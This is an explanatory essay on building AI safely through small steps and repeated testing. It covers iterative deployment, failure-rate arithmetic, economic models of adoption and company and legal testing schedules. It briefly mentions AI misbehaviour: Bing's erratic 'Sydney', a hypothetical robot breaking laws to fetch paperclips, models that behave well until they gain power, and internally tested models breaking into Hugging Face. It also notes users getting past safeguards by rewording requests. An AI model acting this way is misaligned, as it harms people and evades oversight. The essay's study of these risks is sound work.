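# Small steps and repeated testing as a way to build safe AI

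## What building safe AI in small steps means

Iterative development means building a system as a series of versions, and testing and correcting each one before starting the next. Aircraft and cars became safer this way, and some researchers and companies hold that artificial intelligence will too, without a single complete solution. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping bring neural networks into general use, expressed this view in 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He was responding to the launch of OpenAI's Superalignment taskforce. He wrote that nobody can just "solve" the AI alignment problem, let alone in four years (alignment here means getting an AI system to act as its designers intend). Nobody "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets either, he wrote: "Engineering-for-reliability is always a process of continuous & iterative refinement." The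 blogger thezvi included the remark in a collection of reactions to the launch, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how AI systems much smarter than people could follow human intent. The team was to have four years and 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and then use it to "iteratively align superintelligence".

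LeCun and OpenAI disagreed less than it seems, because the plan he attacked also described working "iteratively". LeCun denied that this work would ever be finished, while OpenAI thought it could be. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its announcement that it would count the problem as solved only if the evidence also convinced the machine learning and safety community. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave mid-2027 as the date. The programme proved little either way, since half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

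LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of a start-up, AMI Labs, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). The Korean reporter 박 (2026) writes in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun, speaking in Seoul in October 2026, still argued that building AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He added that AI advances gradually, in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear. His argument depends heavily on this second claim, because refinement assumes that the next version will resemble the last one.

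### One turn of the loop

Developers build a version of an AI system, test it, release it to some users, and watch what happens. They then repair or withdraw it, build the next version, and repeat the process.

The systems in dispute are mostly language models. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) describes them, roughly, as producing text by predicting the most likely next word from patterns in a vast body of training data. More precisely, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word), and the software around it usually picks among the likelier ones partly by chance. The same question can therefore get nine good answers and then a bad one.

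The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. Training adjusts these weights to improve the output. Once training stops, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, because anyone who has the file of weights and enough computers can run it and can change it by training it further.

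The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced by more than a hundred experts, describes the stages of building an AI model and what each one requires. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. It has learned a great deal about language and the world, but its training so far has rewarded it only for continuing text plausibly, and a plausible continuation may be false, rude or dangerous.

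Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training and works differently. The model answers a question or attempts a task and receives a score, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The score may reflect which of several answers people preferred, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. The difference from pre-training matters for safety because the developer is now shaping the model's behaviour towards whatever the score measures. Reinforcement learning is part of what developers call post-training, which also includes further training on examples they have chosen for a particular purpose. Post-training needs far less computing power than pre-training, so a company that finds a fault can usually train against it without starting over.

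The developer then runs evaluations, which are planned tests of what a model can do or what it tends to do. For example, a developer can measure an ability by asking the model to find the security hole in a piece of software, or a tendency by giving it a task with an easy way to cheat and counting how often it cheats. A model may be quite capable of doing something harmful and almost never do it. Developers also evaluate models while building them, typically alternating between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. This forms a small, fast loop within the larger one, and most of its rounds never reach the public.

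The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that an AI system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. Test questions are cleaner than real work, and some have leaked into the training data. This gap is the main reason to count release as part of the safety method, since users bring requests that no tester thought of.

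In a staged release, the developer gives a few users access first and widens access as evidence comes in. Users rarely get the model alone. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Developers also add safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harm. A filter may block a dangerous request before it reaches the model or a dangerous answer before it reaches the user. Training a model to refuse certain requests is also a safeguard. None of these is fully reliable. Users still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into parts that look harmless, so developers use several layers of safeguards.

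Companies then monitor the released model by collecting complaints, tracking measures of performance and looking for misuse. The remedies for any problems they find vary considerably in cost and scope. Changing a filter hides the fault but leaves the model unchanged. Further training changes the weights, and may change other behaviour along with the fault. The most drastic remedy is rollback, in which the developer withdraws the version and restores an earlier one. Whatever the remedy, the developer should apply what it learned from the failure to the next version, for example by adding an evaluation that tests for it.

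Iterative deployment is a company's practice of releasing successive AI systems partly to learn from their use how to make the next one safer. OpenAI has adopted it as a principle. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI contrasts this approach with working backwards from a hypothetical end state, and says that it takes incremental steps, measures and tests continuously, and assesses its models before and after release.

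### Small in which respect

"Small steps" can refer to quite different things, and people who agree on the phrase may disagree on the policy.

Building in small steps can mean making each version only somewhat more capable than the one before, so that most of what developers learned about the old version still holds for the new. OpenAI considers the steady growth of its models' usefulness an advantage for safety in this sense, because society can adapt to each improvement before a bigger one comes. It also warns that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are useful for future systems but do not establish how those systems will behave.

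The size of a step can also refer to access, meaning how many people may use a version and for what. A company might build a model far more capable than its predecessor but show it only to fifty vetted researchers, which is a large step in capability and a small one in access. Or it might release a modest improvement to every customer at once. Close to a billion people now use general-purpose AI, so a minor change can reach a very large number of them before anyone has studied its effects. If a model's risks grow too large, OpenAI says it could run the model only in constrained environments, limit access to trusted users, or release things the AI has made without releasing the AI itself.

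Open publication widens access further, but it also changes the loop. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model. A company that keeps a model on its own machines can change a safeguard for every user overnight or switch the model off. It can do neither to copies that other people have downloaded, and a repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. The *International AI Safety Report* states that nobody can recall open-weight models after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that users can run them where no one is monitoring.

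In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, from his years at Meta, LeCun nevertheless defended the company's decision to give its models away. OpenAI believes about as firmly as he does in refining models from version to version, but it is warier of releasing them. It thinks a developer should consider how a malicious party could feasibly modify a model before sharing the weights. One can also consistently favor small steps in capability while opposing public release of any kind. A developer could improve a model gradually and use every version only inside the company. That would keep outsiders from misusing the model, but the developer would learn nothing from them.

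### How often a rare failure shows itself

Building safe AI in small steps depends on failures appearing where somebody can see them. Whether they do depends partly on arithmetic, and a single formula covers most of it.

Suppose that a model fails in some particular way at a rate *p* per use. A "use" might be one answer, or one long task for an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act on a computer by itself), provided the meaning stays fixed. The chance that a given use goes well is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent uses all go well is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. In every other case the failure has appeared at least once, so the probability of seeing it is:

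**1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

If a failure happens once in 10,000 uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in a test of 1,000 uses is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. Testers would therefore miss it about nine times out of ten. With 10,000 uses, the chance rises to about 63%, which is lower than many people expect. Tests of that size average one failure each, but some have two or three and many have none. After a million uses, which is ordinary for a popular product, at least one failure is practically certain and the expected number is 100.

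The formula assumes that every use carries the same risk and that no use affects another. In practice, a question about medicine may be far more likely to trigger a certain fault than a question about cooking. Once one user finds a wording that defeats a safeguard, others copy it, so failures cluster. It is safest to treat *p* as an average over a particular mix of uses. The average for a set of test questions can differ widely from the average for the public.

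For many faults, these numbers cause little trouble. If the failure is an insulting reply or a wrong date, the hundred people who see it are annoyed, some of them complain, the company trains against it, and the next version is better. The loop works as its defenders claim, with users finding the faults that the test was too small to catch.

Critics of the method object that a failure can be too rare to appear in the tests and too severe for anyone to learn from when it appears in use. If a failure with a rate of one in 10,000 were severe, the test would still miss it nine times in ten, and the first known case might be an attack that the model helped someone carry out. At the extreme, critics worry about a first critical try, the first time a system is capable enough that nobody could recover from its failure. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, raised this worry in a reply to LeCun. She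 agreed with him that there is no single alignment problem to solve once and for all, and that the work requires continuous engineering and policy effort. But she wrote that progress could be very fast and "we might not have the luxury of taking it step by step." thezvi more bluntly criticized LeCun's preferred plan, which as he read it has people wait until they possess the dangerous system before they begin to refine it.

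## The argument for learning from each system in turn

People who favour small steps answer Cotra's worry by asking how else developers would learn what can go wrong. Developers are not very good at predicting how language models will fail. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney". Its developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a handful of turns, but users soon did, and in long conversations it behaved erratically. Supporters of small steps therefore argue that developers should release each system while it is still weak enough for its mistakes to be tolerable, and use what they learn to build the next, stronger one.

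The argument works only if five conditions hold:

1. The next system resembles the present one closely enough that lessons from one apply to the other.
2. Failures show themselves, so that somebody sees them and recognises them as failures.
3. Society can bear the harm that the failures do before anyone repairs them.
4. Developers can repair the fault, and not merely hide it.
5. They finish the repair before they take the next step.

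Meeting the second condition takes more than a large number of users. In an opinion piece for Business and Finance, the economist Joshua Gans recalls the inventor Thomas Midgley Jr., who developed leaded petrol and Freon. Leaded petrol stopped engines from knocking, and Freon was key to refrigeration. But leaded petrol also poisoned people and Freon depleted the ozone layer, and governments eventually banned both. Customers would never have reported the ozone damage, because it didn't affect how well their refrigerators worked.

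The later conditions depend on each other. Suppose people use a model a million times a day and a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, or about 100 times a day. If one case in 50 reaches somebody at the company who recognises it, the company will learn of the fault after about 50 cases, or half a day. If engineers then need ten days to repair it, another 1,000 cases will occur. In this example, slow repair does far more damage than slow detection. Whether society can bear 1,050 cases depends on the harm each one does, so the conditions have to hold for each kind of fault separately. A model may meet all five conditions when the fault is giving a wrong date but fail the third when the fault is helping with a biological weapon.

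### OpenAI's continuous world

OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* relies mostly on the first condition. The company says it used to picture the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, a system that can do any cognitive task as well as a person), as a "discontinuous" moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems.

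The two pictures lead to different policies. If there is going to be a jump, developers can learn little from today's systems about the one that comes after it. They can only rehearse, by treating weak systems with far more caution than their power seems to call for. If progress is continuous, today's system is a good guide to tomorrow's, and a company that keeps it away from users loses useful information. OpenAI concludes that in this case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

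Continuous progress is not quite enough to meet the first condition, though. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues at length that capabilities can rise steadily and still pass a point where the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He also doubts that progress has been so steady, and lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 among the OpenAI systems that felt like jumps when they arrived. He still supports iterative deployment for present systems, provided that companies use it partly to find out when to stop.

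Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a related point to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a good deal from anything it had released before.

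Besides learning from public use, OpenAI says it looks for dangerous behaviour in secure environments, with the model's capabilities restricted, before that behaviour appears in the world. It also layers its safeguards, a practice it borrows from aerospace and nuclear power. Both measures help with the third condition because they reduce the harm the company does while it is still learning.

### The quarrel over GPT-2

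OpenAI illustrated its change of mind with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. The company at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, then released it in stages over the following months. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI attributes this caution to its earlier view that AI progress would be discontinuous.

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI and was closely involved in the GPT-2 release, called this a rewriting of history. He praised most of the statement but wrote on X that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step. He added that none of the caution came from thinking that AGI would arrive in a jump. Nolan reports that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Brundage seems to have the stronger case about the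 history, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and watched what happened, as it now recommends.

His second charge, which matters more for the argument, was that the passage set up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns are alarmists, and a company needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it may do anything except "keep shipping". OpenAI wrote no such rule, and elsewhere in the same statement it says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But it also faults the earlier caution for being out of proportion to the "apparent power" of the models. That standard is hard to meet when a failure is too rare to appear in most tests, because people who are worried about it will usually have no evidence to show.

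Critics wanted OpenAI to publish the whole GPT-2 model at once. The model turned out to be harmless, but that does not settle the dispute over releasing it in stages. thezvi replies that nobody knew at the time what would happen, and that the point of a staged release is to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still switch it off.

### The speed limit on dangerous uses

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar policy through an argument that does not require AI itself to improve smoothly. They accept that AI methods may advance suddenly, but they think the use of those methods for anything important spreads slowly.

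Narayanan and Kapoor compare two systems that learn by repetition. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve in a loop, in which a better car can drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data, which is used to improve the car again. That loop has taken more than two decades. Unlike a lost game of chess, a crash may kill someone, so safety limits how far a company can scale up each round compared with the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI in other consequential work, where no one will trust a system until it has performed reliably with less at stake. They imagine a robot that is asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned, so it would never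 be trusted with an important decision.

If they are right, the third condition is largely met without extra effort, because the dangerous uses come last. The fifth also becomes easier to meet, because adoption that takes decades leaves time for repairs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence is more mixed than this summary suggests. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that someone already suspected the infection. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why hospitals and similar institutions adopt complex models slowly. But hospitals had adopted this one, for a task where errors can kill, before anyone knew that it did not work. Using the tool did expose the fault, as the second condition requires, but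 patients bore the consequences of its errors.

Self-driving cars are better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Waymo, which has a reputation for expanding cautiously, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is part of the reason. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause, and where neither customers nor regulators have punished companies in the same way. It is obvious who is responsible for a crash, but when harm is spread thinly over millions of people, the second condition is much harder to meet, even if everyone can see that something has gone wrong.

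The two authors exclude military AI from their analysis. They treat a model that behaves well until it has gained power as an engineering problem to detect and fix. Such a model is awkward for their argument, which depends on trials in less critical work, because it would pass those trials.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also concedes that the speed limit does little against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisations to change their habits. It says the transition is unlikely to be smooth by default, since schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and will be at real risk. Its remedy is resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. It points out that automated tools for finding security holes have outperformed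 people for years and have been free for anyone to download, and that defenders came to rely on them. Restricting access to new models, it argues, gains a few months at most. This approach amounts to making the third condition true through public investment, whereas the earlier essay relied largely on caution in adoption. The paper admits that governments have so far done little of this.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's gradual effects so far don't show that it is continuous with past technologies, because the effects may arrive gradually at first whatever kind of technology AI is. That seems right, and it also applies to OpenAI's series of steadily more useful systems.

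### Revising the rules along with the models

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, applies the method to safety rules themselves. He proposes that companies should build these rules the way they build products, by putting out an early version and revising it. He has in mind "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to put certain safeguards in place if a model shows a certain dangerous capability.

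Older industries instead assess a short list of defined risks. American nuclear regulators calculate the probability of events that could damage the reactor core, and drug trials measure health effects that the researchers have defined beforehand. Karnofsky argues that AI has no such list. To properly assess whether AI could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, researchers would need to establish which stages of the work AI can speed up, for which weapons and for what sort of person, and they have no past incidents to count. Good data may not exist until the dangerous system has been built. Careful research could take decades to mature, and he thinks it is unrealistic either to halt AI for that long or to go without rules.

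The companies presented their first frameworks as provisional. Google DeepMind called its framework "exploratory", OpenAI labeled its "Beta", and Anthropic described an early iteration. Yet Karnofsky found few public revisions by the end of 2024, so the cycle of revision he recommends had barely begun. He also doubts that governments can copy it, because every change to a law means a new political fight. He suggests that legislators require broad practices, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies.

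The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published Karnofsky's article with a disclosure that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a reason to look hard at the proposal's weak point, that a company free to improve a commitment can also weaken it. Karnofsky would like critics to complain less about rigour and to ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they have left open, but the number of revisions alone doesn't show whether companies are strengthening or weakening their commitments.

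Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, warned that many risks that have not yet appeared could emerge quickly. If they do, rules that improve by revision may lag behind them, and so may repairs to models. He later joined Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he believes that humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but that a leading company can still help by trying out policies that regulators could later impose on everyone.

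### What aviation's safety record cost

Airline safety figures support LeCun's comparison with jets. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, the rate was one per 13.7 million, almost forty times lower, and no general theory of safe flight brought about the improvement.

The de Havilland Comet shows how the loop worked. It entered service in 1952 as the first jet airliner. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets, and engineers who suspected a fire made dozens of modifications. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet broke up near Naples with 21 people on board, and the British authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

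Investigators then submerged a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered its pressure to imitate flights. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Metal fatigue had started cracks at openings in the cabin, where stress was concentrated. De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its test section had survived about 18,000 cycles. But engineers had earlier put that section under unusually high pressure to prove its strength, which hardened the metal at the points where ordinary aircraft cracked. A redesigned Comet began flying across the Atlantic in 1958.

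Three of the five conditions held for the Comet. The first was doubtful, because the Comet flew higher and at greater cabin pressure than earlier airliners, so experience with those was a poor guide. The fifth failed outright in March 1954, when the Comet returned to service with the wrong repair. The method still worked because the third condition held. The two crashes killed fifty-six people, and a crash can kill only the people on board and those beneath. The failures were also impossible to overlook and left wreckage to examine, and the authorities could ground every Comet.

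Aviation also became safer through regulation as well as refinement. Narayanan and Kapoor include early aviation among the industries where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation forced them to bear the costs. Anyone who wants AI to become safe the way aircraft did should presumably also want equivalents of crash investigators and the power to ground a fleet. The comparison doesn't help with a first critical try, because aviation never faced one.

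### Two economic models of waiting

Economists have asked the narrower question of how fast society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Two models lead to opposite answers, largely because they differ in one assumption about learning.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology will cause a disaster with probability μ. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random, at a rate of λ per year. It damages every sector that uses the new technology, and does more damage the more powerful the technology has become. Each of those sectors also has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

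Every year without a disaster is mildly good news. In the model, each such year multiplies the odds that a disaster is coming by e^−λ. The two economists work through an example in which society starts with μ at 20% and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average (λ = 0.05). By their formula, μ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and to about 3% after 40. A sector should switch as soon as:

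**gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck**

The loss if stuck is all the future output that the sector would forgo, plus the continuing damage. Sectors where a disaster would do least damage switch first, and the others follow as μ falls. In the example, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back after a disaster, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a few years' delay matters little when future output will be so large. When the possible damage is small, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

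Waiting is useful in this model because knowledge comes only from the passage of time. The disaster arrives on the same schedule whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people something or add to the risk, and leave both possibilities to later work.

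Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that learning depends on adoption. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance that society finds out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so society learns nothing by waiting without adopting it.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. Suppose also that the probability of harm is 26% and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Adopting AI everywhere then produces a small expected loss in the first period, since 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04, but it also shows whether AI is harmful. If it is, society drops it and loses nothing more. There is a 74% chance that it is harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.74 × 0.9, or about 0.67.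 The expected total is about 0.63, whereas holding back brings nothing, so a planner should adopt at once despite the expected loss in the first period.

This changes if nobody can undo adoption. By the payoffs in Gans's model, the same planner should now adopt AI in about 47% of the economy, which gives a fair chance of discovering the harm without being stuck with all of it. A more optimistic planner, who puts the probability of harm at 20% and would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere, should stop at about 69%. Gans sums up how the chance to learn alters adoption in the first period, compared with having no chance to learn:

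| How society learns of harm | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

OpenAI's case for deployment belongs in the top left corner of the table, because it is strongest for harms that only real use can reveal, from a system that the company can withdraw. Gans thinks that laboratory tests suit products such as drugs and building materials, but work less well where the outcome depends on how people change their behaviour. A laboratory can check whether a chatbot writes a passable essay, but not how pupils are affected when a whole school uses such essays for several years. Testers can, however, find out whether a model can write an effective computer virus without releasing the model to the public, so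 that fault belongs in the bottom row. Gans is also writing mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. His pessimist can take the risk because there is always a second period in which to use the lesson.

In both models, it is unsafe to leave the decision to the companies. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, and a firm in that position would also be too ready to call its release an experiment. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, therefore have a regulator decide whether to release each system immediately or try it first in a sandbox, a restricted setting where developers can test it. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. A trial provides some of the knowledge Gans wants with much less exposure, though a modest one would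 still miss most rare faults.

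## How large a step to take and how often to test

A regulator who tests AI systems in a sandbox must decide when a system has changed enough to need another test. Developers face the same question because they keep training their models, giving them new tools and opening them to new users. An evaluation cadence is the rule for when they must test again. It also limits the size of a step, meaning how much a model can change before anyone examines it again.

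### Four occasions for a new test

The simplest rule is to test on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Outsiders can easily check whether a company kept to it, and regular tests catch changes that nobody planned, such as users finding better ways to prompt an old model. But a model may acquire a dangerous ability the day after a test, and if progress speeds up, models will change more between tests.

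Developers can instead tie tests to training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. More compute has generally meant more capable models, and a company knows how much it has used. A compute rule can also require a test in the middle of a long training run. The rule fails when post-training or new tools improve a model, because they add little compute. A finished model can also do more when it works for longer or in larger groups. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A rule based only on training compute would not cover that arrangement. Some companies therefore use "effective compute", which adds an allowance for better training methods, but they have to estimate the allowance.

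A capability threshold, the trigger in Karnofsky's if-then commitments, comes closest to what people worry about. But a company has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed the threshold. In practice, the company runs quick tests often and thorough ones when the quick ones give a warning, and a quick test can easily understate what a model could do with better tools or prompts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single measurement as a lower bound on a model's abilities. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out. Thresholds also don't help with a danger for which nobody has set one.

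The last occasion for testing is a change of stage, from training to use inside the company and then to public release. The model's weights may stay the same while its access and users change completely. Many early rules put their main check just before public release, which is too late to prevent harm during training or testing. In July 2026, for example, models that OpenAI was still testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

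### The arithmetic of waiting

If capability doubles every *d* days and tests are *T* days apart, then between one test and the next it grows by a factor of:

**2^(*T*/*d*)**

Using this formula requires a measure of capability for which doubling makes sense. The best known comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's estimates of the doubling time have ranged from about seven months (207 days) for the years from 2019 to 2025 down to 89 days for the period since 2024. A common figure is about four months.

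| Time between tests | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 1 year | 3.4 times | 8.0 times | 17 times |

Testing every six months would allow less than one doubling between tests under the old trend, but two under the fastest estimate. To keep every step below a doubling, a company would have to test at least once per doubling time, or about every three months under that estimate.

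The formula also shows how much time a test result leaves before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose models become dangerous at a certain time horizon, and today's test puts a model at 40% of that level. Its time horizon has to grow 2.5 times to reach the dangerous level, which takes about 274 days at the slowest of the three rates, 161 at the middle one and 118 at the fastest. With tests every 182 days, the next one would come in time only at the slowest rate. At the fastest, the model would be dangerous for about two months before anyone tested it again. A company that cannot test more often can act at a lower threshold. With six months between tests and capability doubling every 89 days, it would have to act when the model reached about a quarter of the dangerous level.

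If the compute behind the largest models grows fivefold a year, a rule that requires a test after every fourfold increase would call for one every log 4 / log 5 years, or a little over ten months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow about sixfold between tests. If better methods also make each unit of compute three times as effective every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and the same rule applied to effective compute would call for a test about every six months.

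None of this measures danger directly. A model's horizon may double without the model getting any closer to being able to make a biological weapon, or a single doubling may take it from usually failing at a certain kind of cyberattack to usually succeeding.

### How well anyone knows the doubling time

The fast and slow estimates come largely from the same data. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR obtained a doubling time of 89 days by fitting the trend to models released since 2024, and 131 days by starting a year earlier. A short recent period shows a change of pace sooner, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual model affects the estimate more. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months on a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires an 80% success rate.

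In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption and lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. This hardly alters the trend, because a 20% cut is about a third of one doubling and the series had doubled many times. A larger problem is that the tasks have become too easy. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. So the measure people use to judge the size of a step became unreliable just as the steps seemed to be getting larger.

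METR also tried to measure progress inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and let METR's researchers study internal data and interview staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to the Associated Press story in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's policy, reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI doing AI research. It also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

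If progress becomes twice as fast, the growth between two tests is squared. A step of 1.8 times becomes one of 3.4, and a step of 2.8 becomes one of almost 8. A company that keeps its old testing schedule would then be taking much larger steps without having decided to.

### What companies and governments require

The first versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all included a number for compute. Europe's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI and state laws in California and New York came later. Companies may sign the *Code of Practice* to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

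| Rule | When a new assessment or report is due |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Effective compute up fourfold, or three months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Effective compute up fourfold, or six months' worth of improvements in post-training and prompting |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Effective compute more than doubled, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Effective compute up sixfold, or three months' progress in fine-tuning (further training) |
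| EU *Code of Practice*, 2025 | Light tests at points the company chooses, a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and updated reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53, in force since 2026 | A report with each new or substantially changed model, and a summary of risks from internal use, by default every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 2027 | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |

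The companies' numbers differ a good deal. With raw compute growing fivefold a year, a twofold rule would mean testing about every five months and a sixfold rule about every thirteen. The companies have also moved away from numbers. OpenAI dropped its twofold rule from the 2025 version. In 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its fixed intervals with regular tests and an "alert threshold", set low enough to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next test. This threshold provides the margin from the arithmetic above. It is a sensible idea, but it works only if the company has estimated the speed of progress correctly, and outsiders can no longer tell from the dates whether a test is late.

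The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets requirements for two levels of capability. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" capability before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders may accept or reject them.

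OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the requirements of Californian and European law, is less definite about timing. Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", and in some cases the framework covers models used only inside the company. It is firmer about testing before deployment, when every covered model goes through a set of tests that take few enough resources to repeat. These tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, and OpenAI checks worrying results with experts, red teaming and more resource-intensive outside evaluations. OpenAI has also committed to considering at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must revise a report sooner if post-training changes what the model can do.

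The laws mostly govern disclosure. SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The requirement to report on internal use matters most for how often developers test, because it covers models that the public has never seen. But Business Standard notes that neither the state laws nor the EU's AI Act limit how fast models may improve themselves. A company could take a very large step, describe it correctly in its reports and comply with the law.

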